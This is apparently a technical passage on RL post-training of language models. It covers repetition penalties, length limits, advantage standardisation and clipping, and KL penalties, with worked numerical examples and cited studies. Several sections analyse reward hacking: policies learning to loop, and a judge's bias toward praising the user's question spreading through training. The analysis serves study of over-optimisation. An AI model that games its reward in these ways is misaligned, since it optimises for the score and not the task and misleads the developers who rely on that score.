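In PPO, a token's advantage is the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, minus the second model's prediction of that sum. Developers can discount later rewards with a discount factor of γ, so that a reward k tokens later counts for γ^k of its value.

Suppose a rollout has 2,000 useful tokens followed by a loop of 1,000 penalised tokens, with a total penalty of 50. Without a discount, every useful token gets the full −50, just as it would if the penalty were a single deduction for the whole rollout. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last useful token gets −4.95 and a token 500 places earlier gets −0.03. The penalty then mainly lowers the probability of the tokens in the loop and just before it.

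Yeo and colleagues gave each kind of reward its own discount factor. They left the correctness reward undiscounted because early steps in a solution deserve credit for a correct answer thousands of tokens later. When they discounted it by 0.99 too, the policy abandoned approaches too quickly and finished below its starting accuracy on all four tests. The usual form of GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so developers who use it would need an extra term to penalise particular tokens.

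This table shows accuracy in per cent for different discounts on the repetition charge, with the correctness reward undiscounted:

| Discount factor | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 (no discount) | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

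A mild discount was best on three of the four tests, but a discount factor of 0.99 did worse than no discount on three of the four. The discount also changes the size of the penalty. However long the loop, the penalty at any one token can't exceed 5 points at 0.99 or 50 points at 0.999. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that a more local penalty trains the model better.

### With and without the penalty

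In their main comparison, Yeo and colleagues trained the same model with and without the repetition penalty, using a discount factor of 0.99. The policy trained with the penalty scored better on the tests and wrote shorter answers. They plotted accuracy and length but not the amount of repetition, so the comparison does not show how much repetition the penalty removed.

They also noticed that the policy repeated itself more when its training accuracy was low, and that it then needed a stronger penalty. This is probably because looping earns a higher reward than stopping with a wrong answer. A policy that stops at 3,600 tokens with a wrong answer gets −8.5. If it loops until token 12,900, it gets −0.2 for the answer and loses at most 5 to the discounted repetition penalty.

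The repetition penalty doesn't control length in general either. Another run used the penalty but gave longer correct answers higher rewards, and the answers grew explosively.

### Other attempts to reduce repetition

A very mild repetition penalty may have no effect. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a classifier to label parts of a model's reasoning and penalised repeated content 10% more than other text. Accuracy on single attempts was 0.30 percentage points below the baseline and answers were 10 tokens shorter, but the confidence intervals for both differences included zero.

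Training a model hard against repetition can damage it. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes applying direct preference optimisation to a 27-billion-parameter model that reads and writes text one byte at a time. The training paired a clean sample with a highly repetitive one for each prompt and taught the model to prefer the clean one. Over 140 steps, the share of bad samples fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but on 300 grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 80.7% and the average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens.

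A training penalty can also only reduce repetition if some rollouts are repetitive. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a report on a model that transcribes documents, describes early GRPO runs in which few rollouts hit the token limit because the sampling temperature was 1.0. (A higher temperature makes the model choose less likely tokens more often.) The model's most predictable output was still as repetitive as before. The developers lowered the temperature to 0.8 to keep some unfinished rollouts in the training data, although other settings also differed between the runs.

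Making recently used tokens less likely during generation reduced looping, but it can suppress valid repeats, such as the same digit in several cells of a table.

### Repetition in stories scored by a judge

A model trained on a learned score can become more repetitive even when it has no incentive to write at length. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short fiction of at most 1,024 tokens. A frozen copy of the starting model judged the stories, and the reward contained no repetition penalty.

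In the plain version, the judge scores one story at a time from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. In the paper's own method, the judge compares every pair of the eight stories written for a prompt, one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion always gets half the weight.

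| | Repetition score | Entropy at the end, relative to the start | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.51 | – | – |
| Plain rubric scores | 13.58 | 0.73 | 57.5% |
| Pairwise comparisons and growing list of criteria | 7.52 | 0.93 | 73.9% |

The repetition score comes from an open-source tool that counts repeated word sequences. Motwani and colleagues don't define its unit, so the three numbers can only be compared with each other. Plain rubric training raised the score by 18%, and their own method lowered it by 35%. Entropy measures how varied the policy's next-token choices are. GPT-5.2, which wasn't used in training, judged the wins.

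The plain version shows over-optimisation. Its learned score climbed almost to the maximum while its win rate did not improve consistently, and a few of its stories contained stray symbols or words in other languages. Three professional annotators preferred the other method's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.

They changed two things at once, adding pairwise comparison and the growing list, and measured repetition only in these three models. Pairwise comparison seems to have mattered more for quality, with 69.6% wins when they used it without the growing list and 55.7% when they used the growing list without it. One reason may be that absolute scores leave little to learn from once nearly every story scores close to the maximum, whereas a comparison still has a winner. But a judge that prefers a repetitive story will also prefer it in a comparison, so the lower repetition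 depends on this judge's preferences.

### A practitioner's diagnosis

Verma (2026) describes a failure called repetition hacking in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one to eight GPUs with checked rewards. Usually between steps 50 and 150, the policy drifts away from the reference model and its text turns into loops or nonsense. The reward stays flat or rises while a separate judge's score falls. Verma blames a weak KL penalty combined with a reward that has extra terms for surface features, such as length or keywords. He recommends a KL penalty weight of at least 0.005, together with a repetition penalty and a gradual penalty for overlong outputs.

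In one run described in the book, the training score stayed at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, but Verma doesn't link that decline to repetition. Verma names the run for several other failures in the same catalogue, but names no run and gives no counts for repetition. The diagnosis and the threshold of 0.005 are therefore advice from experience.

The policy of Yeo and colleagues learned to repeat itself even with a KL weight of 0.01, twice the recommended minimum. Their rewards went as low as −10, and a given KL weight has less effect when rewards are larger in magnitude, so no single threshold can suit every run. Motwani and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to their method cut its win rate from 73.9% to 50.5%, no better than the starting model. A strong enough penalty may prevent repetition partly by stopping the policy from learning anything.

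### Three treatments of outputs that reach the limit

Every training run has a token limit, and developers must choose the reward for rollouts that reach it. A reward of zero isn't always enough to stop answers from growing too long. Yeo and colleagues first trained two models with a reward of 1 for answers verified as correct and 0 otherwise. In both, answers lengthened until many hit the limit, and training accuracy eventually dropped to near zero. The formula with −10 for reaching the limit gave more stable runs, but it also changed the reward for every other answer, so the −10 may not explain the improvement.

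DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance published in 2025, handles the length limit in two other ways. It reduces the reward linearly as a rollout approaches the limit, and it excludes from the update any rollout that reaches the limit.

The table shows an invented group of rollouts with checked rewards and a limit of 10,000 tokens. The gradual penalty subtracts up to 1 point over the last 2,000 tokens before the limit. The last three columns give each rollout's reward minus the group's mean.

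| Rollout | Tokens | Result | Scored as a failure | Gradual penalty | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | correct | +0.50 | +0.88 | +0.50 |
| B | 9,000 | correct | +0.50 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| C | 5,000 | wrong | −0.50 | −0.13 | −0.50 |
| D | 10,000 | cut off | −0.50 | −1.13 | no update |

Only the gradual penalty distinguishes A from B, so it starts to favour shorter answers before any rollout reaches the limit. It also penalises D more than C.

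### Does dropping them teach the policy anything?

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze argues that dropping overlong rollouts from training puts no pressure on the policy to avoid them. Users of the finished model will see its overlong outputs, since nobody filters those out after training.

We can check this with a simplified policy that has only three options on a prompt: it can finish with a correct answer (probability p), finish with a wrong one, or overrun (probability o). Training adjusts a separate preference for each option, and only a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Averaged over many groups, the update lowers the preference for overrunning by

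- p·o if overrunning counts as a failure,
- p·o² if the algorithm drops the overlong rollouts after calculating the group's mean, and
- 0 if it drops them before calculating the mean.

With p = 0.5 and o = 0.1, these come to 0.05, 0.005 and 0. kalomaze reports that DAPO calculates the mean first and criticises this as an additional bias. In this model, however, that bias is the only pressure against overrunning, and it is a tenth as strong as the pressure from scoring the rollouts as failures. The argument is therefore nearly right for checked rewards.

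Dropping rollouts that exceed the length limit also shifts training toward easier problems, because harder ones usually need longer reasoning. If 5% of rollouts overrun on an easy prompt and 60% on a hard one, groups of 16 keep about 15 rollouts for the easy prompt and 6 for the hard one. Scoring these rollouts as failures instead can discourage reasoning that would have reached a correct answer with more space, which is a problem if users will have a higher limit than the policy had in training.

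The training evidence is less clear than the arithmetic. kalomaze points to Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce a DeepSeek reasoning model. Its developers called dropping essential for stability, then saw rewards rise while test results got worse. They reported that larger batches fixed the problem, but kalomaze thinks their graphs show a less consistent improvement. kalomaze also concedes that too many things varied to prove that dropping was the cause. According to the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, ran without dropping.

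The size of the limit also matters. Yeo and colleagues trained with context windows of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the same number of samples, and the 8,000-token window gave the best results. They think a policy needs more training to make use of a longer window.

### The same choice with a learned score

When the reward comes from checking the final answer, a rollout cut off at the length limit usually has no answer and scores zero, so dropping it removes a punishment. A reward model may give the same rollout a high score, so dropping it can remove a reward for length. This may explain why replacing overlong rollouts with others shortened answers on one of the three datasets Singhal and colleagues used.

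When an algorithm discards summaries cut off by the length limit, it matters whether it does so before or after calculating the mean score. Suppose three finished summaries score 3, 4 and 5, and a cut-off one scores 6. The mean of all four is 4.5, so the finished summaries have advantages of −1.5, −0.5 and +0.5. If the algorithm then drops the cut-off summary, the remaining advantages are negative on average, and the update discourages finishing. Calculating the mean from only the finished summaries avoids this, but it gives the policy no direct incentive to stop in time.

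Scoring the cut-off rollout as a failure does create that pressure if the failing score is low enough. Zero works for ReLook because its judge's scores are never negative. Many reward models give negative scores to ordinary answers, so a cut-off rollout scored zero could outscore every finished one in its group. Developers can avoid this by scoring the cut-off rollout below the lowest-scoring finished one.

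## Standardising and clipping rewards and advantages

Because the algorithm standardises scores within a group, giving a cut-off rollout a very low score shrinks the differences between the advantages of the finished ones. Suppose three finished summaries score 3, 4 and 5. If the cut-off summary gets 2, the advantages of the finished ones run from −0.45 to +1.34. If it gets −20, the standard deviation grows so much that they run only from +0.48 to +0.67, and the update reinforces the best and worst of them almost equally.

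Developers standardise anyway because raw scores make training noisier. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains that normalising a reward model's scores over a batch reduces the variance of the updates, and that high variance slows learning and sometimes leads to a worse policy. If the raw scores were all positive, the update would also push up the probability of every sampled text, though by different amounts.

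### Four ways to set the scale

In these formulas, r is a rollout's reward, m is a mean and s is a standard deviation.

- Over a group: A = (r − m_group) / s_group. This is the GRPO formula.
- Over a batch: A = (r − m_batch) / s_batch, where the batch contains the rollouts for many prompts.
- Mixed: A = (r − m_group) / s_batch. ReLook and DLER use versions of this.
- Over a running average: A = (r − m_run) / s_run. After each batch, the algorithm moves m_run a small step towards the batch's mean, for example to 0.99·m_run + 0.01·m_batch, and updates the variance in the same way.

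Clipping at a bound c then replaces A with min(c, max(−c, A)). With c = 2, an advantage of 2.6 becomes 2, one of −3 becomes −2, and one of 1.4 stays the same.

The choice between subtracting the batch mean and the group mean matters more for learned scores than for checked ones. Training a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt does not require its scores to be comparable across prompts. The model might score all answers about cooking around 6 and all answers about tax law around 2. With a batch mean of 4, every cooking answer gets a positive advantage and every tax answer a negative one, whatever their quality. Subtracting the group's mean removes this offset.

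A batch mean helps when all rollouts in a group fail equally, because it makes their advantages negative instead of zero, which discourages the failures. However, it also reinforces everything about a group in which all rollouts succeed, including any padding.

### One outlier in a group of eight

Suppose a judge scores eight web pages 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.70, 0.69, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.95. The mean is 0.735 and the standard deviation, dividing by eight, is 0.082. The table also shows the results for a running standard deviation of 0.05, an invented value.

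| Score | Rollouts | Score minus mean | Group standardisation | Clipped at 2 | Running deviation | Clipped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1 | −0.045 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 0.70 | 3 | −0.035 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 0.71 | 2 | −0.025 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.72 | 1 | −0.015 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.95 | 1 | +0.215 | +2.63 | +2.00 | +4.30 | +2.00 |

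Under group standardisation, clipping reduces the last page's contribution to the update by about a quarter. The eight advantages sum to zero before clipping and −0.63 after it. To make them sum to zero again, a developer can subtract their new mean, −0.08, from each, which raises the outlier to 2.08.

The outlier also pushes the other seven pages below the mean, so the update lowers the probability of even the second-best page, which scored 0.72. Clipping the outlier's advantage doesn't change this, because the algorithm has already used the 0.95 to calculate the mean. If the judge gave the 0.95 by mistake, that mistake lowers the probability of the second-best page.

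### The largest possible advantage

The 2.63 in the example is close to the largest value that group standardisation can produce in a group of eight. To see why, call the largest advantage z. Standardised values sum to zero, so the other n − 1 advantages sum to −z. Their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, in which case each is −z/(n − 1) and the squares add up to z²/(n − 1). The squares of all n standardised values add up to exactly n, so

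z² + z²/(n − 1) ≤ n, which gives z ≤ √(n − 1).

The limit applies equally to negative advantages. A value reaches it only when all the other scores are identical.

| Rollouts standardised together | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.65 |
| 16 | 3.87 |
| 64 | 7.94 |
| 256 | 15.97 |
| 1,024 | 31.98 |

Clipping z-scores at 3 has no effect in groups of eight rollouts, and can only have one in groups of at least 11. In a group of eight, the squared z-scores sum to 8, so clipping at 2 affects a rollout only if it accounts for more than half of the group's total squared deviation. At most one rollout per group can meet that condition. Some software divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which lowers the largest possible z-score in a group of eight to 2.47.

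Standardising over a batch raises the limit on how large a standardised value can be, so clipping has a larger effect. This applies to ReLook's bound of 2, though ReLook includes no comparison of different bounds. Standardising with a running average sets no such limit, because the current outlier barely affects the standard deviation it is divided by.

### Noise at full size

Standardisation amplifies noise in the judge's scores when the rollouts are equally good. If eight such rollouts score 0.700, 0.701, 0.699, 0.702, 0.698, 0.700, 0.701 and 0.699, the standard deviation is 0.0012 and the advantages run from −1.63 to +1.63. A group with the same pattern but scores between 0.50 and 0.90, where the differences probably mean something, gets the same advantages. Clipping the advantages at ±2 doesn't help because they are all already within that range.

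Noise of this kind is common in learned scores. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note that a reward model's score can vary substantially when only the surface wording of a text changes. They connect this to the number of possible texts, which is so large that the reward model usually never saw the reworded answer in training.

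The effect probably gets worse as training proceeds. Real differences within a group shrink as the policy's answers become more alike, while the reward model's bias toward certain phrases or lengths stays the same. Group standardisation rescales the remaining reward differences to the usual size, so this bias can largely determine whether an answer's advantage is positive or negative.

When all eight scores are identical, the update is zero, and software usually adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. *PowerAtlas* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.000001 in a GRPO run where a rule-based scorer rewards electricity schedules. A constant that small leaves the noisy group's advantages almost unchanged. A constant of 0.01 would shrink them to at most 0.18, while the group with scores between 0.50 and 0.90 would still reach 1.51. Developers could choose the constant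 by having the judge score reworded copies of the same answer and measuring the spread.

### Testing the choices side by side

In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared common training tricks in one set-up. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checked rewards, using 128 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt. They used three training sets of 5,000 problems each, ranging from easy to hard, and plotted test accuracy curves on six sets of mathematics problems.

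With rewards of 0 and 1, group standardisation gave steadier training and higher final accuracy than batch standardisation or no standardisation. Batch standardisation often collapsed when a few outliers dominated an unbalanced batch, but it worked well again with rewards of −1 and 1. The formula doesn't support the reported explanation, which was the larger scale of the new rewards. Doubling every reward and subtracting 1 leaves the standardised values unchanged, because the numerator and the divisor both double. The cause must lie in some part of the training that the formula leaves out, or in chance differences between runs.

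They next removed the division by the standard deviation and only subtracted the mean. On easy problems, the policy soon got nearly every answer right, so the standard deviation fell towards zero and dividing by it produced very large updates. Training without the division was more stable and more accurate. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and removing the division made little difference.

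The mixed formula, which subtracts the group's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation, did better than group standardisation on both model sizes. It keeps small differences small while still measuring each reward against the mean for its own prompt. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to omitting the division, because extreme values then dominate when rewards vary a lot.

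Liu, Liu and colleagues also relay an argument from the developers of REINFORCE++, an algorithm that standardises over the batch, that optimising too hard within a single prompt encourages reward hacking, especially when the policy's answers to it are similar. The stretched noise in the previous example is one way this could happen. But the comparison can't test the argument, since the policy had no learned score to exploit. It also doesn't test a bound on advantages, because the experiments described as advantage clipping changed the limits of ratio clipping instead.

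### Using a prompt's history

Dynamic clipping policy optimisation, or DCPO, deals with tied groups by remembering earlier rewards for the same prompt. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, calculate two standardised values for each rollout. One, A_new, uses only the current group. The other, A_total, uses the mean and deviation of every reward the policy has received on that prompt so far. On the policy's i-th encounter with the prompt, they form two blends:

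- A_new · (i − 1)/i + A_total · 1/i
- A_new · 1/i + A_total · (i − 1)/i

The final advantage is whichever blend is closer to zero.

Suppose the policy has seen a problem twice, with 4 successes in 16 rollouts, and now fails all 8 new rollouts. A_new is zero. The full history has 4 successes in 24 rollouts, so A_total is −0.45 and the final advantage is −0.15. This group would contribute nothing under GRPO, but here it weakly pushes the policy away from these failures. A prompt that the policy has always solved or always failed still contributes nothing.

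Yang and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on about 25,000 mathematics problems with checked answers. On average, 71.8% of rollouts had a non-zero advantage under DCPO, compared with 43.8% under GRPO. DAPO avoids ties by discarding tied groups and sampling new ones, but it needed three to five times as many rollouts as DCPO for the same number of updates.

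In an ablation on a 7-billion-parameter model, smoothing alone clearly improved on GRPO and came close to DAPO, though only the training curves show this. The complete method averaged 45.2% on three competition tests, compared with 41.6% for GRPO. Only part of this 3.6-point gain comes from smoothing, because the complete method also changes ratio clipping and how the loss averages over tokens.

DCPO assumes that the rewards for a prompt come from roughly the same distribution throughout training. Over-optimisation of a learned score breaks this assumption because the scores keep climbing. If all eight rollouts use the same exploit and tie at a score above the prompt's history, GRPO gives them an advantage of zero and DCPO gives them a small positive one. DCPO's smoothing would then reinforce the exploit, although the 1/i factor weakens this effect each time the prompt comes back.

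### What clipping can do about an exploit

Clipping works best against isolated scoring errors. If a judge mistakenly gives one page 0.95, clipping reduces that page's effect on the update by a quarter, and the next batch will have different pages and different mistakes.

A steady bias is harder to stop. Suppose a judge adds a small bonus to any answer that ends by praising the user's question, and eight rollouts are otherwise equal. The advantages depend only on how many of the eight contain the praise:

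| Rollouts with praise | Their advantage | Clipped at 2 | Advantage of the others | Clipped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +2.00 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −2.00 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The size of the bonus makes no difference, because standardisation removes the scale. The clip slows the initial spread of the praise, then has no effect until only one rollout lacks it. At every stage, the update raises the probability of praise and lowers that of answers without it, because a positive advantage clipped at 2 is still positive. Over many steps, the policy therefore still learns the bias. Once all eight rollouts contain the praise, their rewards are tied and nothing pushes the policy back.

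In practice the rollouts also differ in quality. If the bonus is small compared with those differences, the behaviour it rewards spreads slowly, but the bonus makes up a growing share of the standardised gap as the answers become more alike.

### Dropping outliers

R1-Reward drops extreme advantages instead of clipping them to a bound. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, so the policy was itself a kind of reward model. Most of the reward came from rule-based checks. The policy earned 1 for agreeing with the preference label, another 0.5 if a second model also judged its reasoning consistent with that choice, and 0.5 for the right format.

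The task has only two possible answers and the policy learned it quickly, so nearly every rollout in a batch was soon correct. If 255 rollouts score 1 and one scores 0, batch standardisation gives the failure an advantage of about −16, the largest magnitude possible in a batch of 256. The filter sets any advantage beyond ±3 to zero.

Zeroing the lone failure prevents a huge update, but the policy then learns nothing from that failure. With rewards of 0 and 1, if a share f of the batch fails, each failure has an advantage of −√((1 − f)/f), which is below −3 when f is below 10%. The filter therefore discards every failure when accuracy is above 90% and every success when accuracy is below 10%, whereas clipping at ±3 would keep them.

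With a learned score, the filter completely removes a rollout whose score is falsely high, whereas clipping the score would still push the policy towards that rollout. But the filter also removes a rollout that really is far better than the others, because the algorithm can't tell the two apart.

Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested the models on VL-RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known preferences:

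| Training | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on hallucination cases |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o's reasoning only | 64.80% | 72.27% |
| Full method | 71.92% | 85.71% |
| Without the advantage filter | 68.96% | 77.45% |
| Without an extra limit on probability ratios | 67.36% | 77.44% |

Most of the filter's three-point effect comes from the hallucination cases, and the table has no error bars. Without either safeguard, REINFORCE++ collapsed after about 150 steps and produced garbled output up to the length limit. Removing just one safeguard made training less stable, and the answers no longer settled at a shorter length, but the runs still produced usable models.

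### Keeping the sign right

Clipping can also correct the direction of an update if answers are labelled as correct or incorrect. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (October 2025), which penalises length only in correct answers, clips advantages this way because the length penalty can make a correct answer's advantage negative.

Suppose seven of eight answers are correct, and one of the seven is much longer than the other six. With the paper's settings, the rewards are 1.06 for each short correct answer, 0.63 for the long one and 0 for the wrong one. The mean is 0.875, so the long correct answer gets a standardised advantage of −0.68 and the update makes it less likely.

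The opposite error occurs when one of eight rollouts hits the length limit and gets a reward of −1. If the other seven are wrong and get 0, standardising gives each of them an advantage of +0.38, and the update reinforces seven wrong answers only because they ended before the limit.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* applies two rules after standardising:

- A correct answer's advantage can't go below the smallest positive advantage in its group.
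- A wrong answer's advantage can't go above zero.

In the first example, the clip raises the long correct answer's advantage from −0.68 to +0.52, the same as that of the short correct answers. The update no longer discourages the long correct answer, but it also no longer favours the short ones over it. The length penalty can still shorten answers through groups in which the longer correct ones stay above the mean.

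The only evidence for the clip by itself is a plot of GRPO training accuracy under a length penalty, with and without the clip. The ablation table has no row for the clip alone, but it includes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty and the clip but without the method's third component, which gives less weight to reasoning after the correct answer. That model averaged 68.9% on four mathematics tests, slightly below the starting model's 69.3% and well below GRPO's 71.3%, so the clip evidently didn't remove all of the penalty's damage. The complete method scored 71.1%, with answers 36% shorter than GRPO's.

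These rules depend on knowing which answers are correct. With a learned score, a developer would have to pick a threshold above which an answer counts as good, and the one Li, Lou and colleagues tried for their length penalty did not work well.

### Which of these studies measured over-optimisation

| Study | Training reward | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | checked | test accuracy |
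| Yang and colleagues | checked | test accuracy and share of rollouts used |
| Zhang and colleagues | mostly checked, with a small judged bonus | accuracy, loss and answer length |
| *Towards Flash Thinking* | known answers, compared by a trained model | accuracy, answer length and redundant reasoning |

None of these four studies tracked a learned score against a gold score, so they show effects only on stability and accuracy. *Towards Flash Thinking* came closest, scoring its training rollouts with both a trained model and a fixed rule. The two scores differed by 3% to 5% and followed the same trend throughout. This is reassuring about the trained model, but that model was given the correct answer, which left the policy little to exploit.

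Singhal and colleagues scaled rewards, and *ODIN* clipped them. Both used learned scores and had a separate judge compare the trained policies, so their results bear more directly on over-optimisation.

### Capping the score before standardising

*ODIN* clips the learned reward before the algorithm calculates advantages. Unlike advantage clipping, this can remove the incentive to pursue very high scores.

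However, group standardisation can undo most of the cap's effect. In the group of eight pages, a cap that lowers the last score from 0.95 to 0.80 shrinks its lead over the mean from 0.215 to 0.084. The standard deviation shrinks by almost the same proportion, from 0.082 to 0.033, so the page's advantage falls only from 2.63 to 2.56. The cap reduces the advantage substantially only if the divisor comes from elsewhere, such as the batch or a running average.

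With a cap of 0.70, seven of the eight pages tie at 0.70, and the page that scored 0.69 becomes the outlier, with an advantage of −2.65, even though the gap of 0.01 was probably noise. A cap therefore has to be higher than the scores of ordinary good answers, and more groups will reach it as the policy improves. When every rollout in a group is at the cap, the advantages are zero and the pressure to raise the score further stops. Whether training stops too early or too late depends on where the learned score and the gold score diverge, and the developers would need human judgements or a better reward model to find that point.

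### Capped and differenced scores for reasoning steps

Some reward models score each step of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. Pan and colleagues write the training objective in this case as the expected sum of the step scores. The policy can therefore raise its reward by adding steps with positive scores, for example by restating a correct step several times.

When step scores are summed, capping each one at, say, 0.8 still lets a model gain up to 0.8 by adding a step. If developers also subtract the cap, a step with score R earns min(R − 0.8, 0), which is never more than zero. Alternatively, the first step can earn its own score and each later step its score minus the previous step's. The earlier scores then cancel in the sum, leaving only the last step's score.

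Here are four invented solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Plain sum | Capped | Differenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three real steps | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the last step restated three times | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| The same three steps, then a confident closing line | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.98 | 3.18 | −0.3 | 0.98 |
| A one-step guess | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

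Both repairs remove the reward for restating a step, but with capped scores the one-step guess scores higher than the full solution, because every uncertain step lowers the total and the guess has only one. A policy trained this way could learn to skip the difficult parts or merge several steps into one. Differenced scores rank the full solution above the guess, but their total depends entirely on the last step, so if the judge overrates the closing line, the whole reward rises.

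The capped and differenced rewards also treat mistakes differently. If a solution's steps score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 because the policy made a mistake and corrected it, the capped reward is −0.5, while the differenced reward is 0.9, the same as for a solution without the mistake. Developers who want a model to explore and correct itself would prefer the differenced reward, but they would have to guard the final step, for example by replacing its score with a check of the answer.

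## Ratio clipping and KL penalties

Ratio clipping and the KL penalty limit how far the policy moves, whatever reward it is trained on. Ratio clipping compares the policy with the version that sampled the current rollouts, while the KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning.

### Ratio clipping on one token

For a token in a rollout, let r be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Let A be the rollout's advantage and ε the limit, often 0.2. PPO and GRPO raise the average over tokens of

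min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) cuts r to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

Suppose the policy sampled a token with a probability of 0.10, and the rollout's advantage is +1. Raising the probability to 0.11 raises the objective from 1.0 to 1.1, and raising it to 0.12 gives 1.2. At 0.15, the objective is still 1.2, so raising the probability past 0.12 has no benefit. With an advantage of −1, lowering the probability below 0.08 doesn't improve the objective any further.

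The minimum in the formula matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. If the probability of the token with advantage +1 has dropped from 0.1 to 0.07, the objective is 0.7 rather than the clipped 0.8, so the update still pushes the probability back up.

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability past the clip limit, but the probability can still move past it. All tokens share the same model weights, so an update that raises the probabilities of thousands of other tokens can also raise this one to 0.15. This token's term in the objective has zero slope there, so it doesn't pull the probability back.

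On the first update after sampling, the ratio r is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect. It matters only when the algorithm takes several update steps on the same rollouts to avoid sampling new ones for each step.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why reuse needs a limit. The reward is for the whole text, whose probability changes by the product of its token ratios. The usual algorithms instead add up a separate term for each token, which is accurate only while the ratios stay close to 1. If each of 100 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, the product is 1.105, and adding the increases to 1 gives 1.100. If each becomes 20% more probable, the product is about 83 million, but the sum is only 21.

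The Qwen team at Alibaba tested ratio clipping on a model with 30 billion parameters. When they used each batch for a single update, the basic algorithm without clipping was the most stable. When they split a batch into several updates, they needed both clipping and a fix specific to their model's architecture. Ratio clipping therefore guards against stale samples, but it works the same way whether or not the score used to compute the advantage is reliable.

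### Why a bounded update doesn't bound the run

The baseline for the comparison changes with each batch, because it is the policy that sampled that batch. Suppose the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.5 at the natural end of an answer, and every batch lowers it by the full 20%. The probability is 0.054 after 10 batches. After 40 batches, as in the ReLook run, it is 0.00007, so the policy almost never stops there.

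Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadrupled the divergence. They add that PPO's limit on each update makes the total grow much more slowly than it otherwise would. This indirect restraint seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

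### The KL penalty

In PPO, the reward model's score arrives at the last token. With a KL penalty, every token, including the last, also receives

−β · log( probability under the policy / probability under the reference model )

where β is the penalty weight. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the logarithm is 1.10, and a weight of 0.05 costs the rollout 0.055 points. A token that the policy finds less likely than the reference model does earns a small bonus. Averaged over the policy's own rollouts, the sum of the logarithms is the KL divergence.

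GRPO subtracts the KL divergence, averaged over the rollout's tokens, directly in the objective rather than from the reward. Standardising the scores within a group therefore doesn't rescale the penalty. When those scores are close together, standardisation magnifies their differences, so a fixed KL weight restrains the policy less than one would expect from the raw scores.

### Loops are expensive to start and cheap to continue

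The starting model gives a low probability to the first repeat of a sentence but a high probability to later ones, so the KL penalty for a loop is much larger for the first repeat than for the rest. The table assumes a policy that has learned to repeat one sentence and gives each further copy a probability of 0.8. The starting model's probabilities are invented, and β is 0.05.

| Repeat | Probability under the reference model | Log ratio (nats) | Penalty |
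|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0000001 | 15.9 | 0.79 |
| Second | 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.22 |
| Third | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Tenth | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If the reward model mistakenly adds 0.1 points for each repeat, a loop of three repeats gains 0.3 points but incurs a penalty of 1.06. Each later repeat adds at most 0.05 to the penalty, so the reward for a loop of 20 repeats exceeds its penalty.

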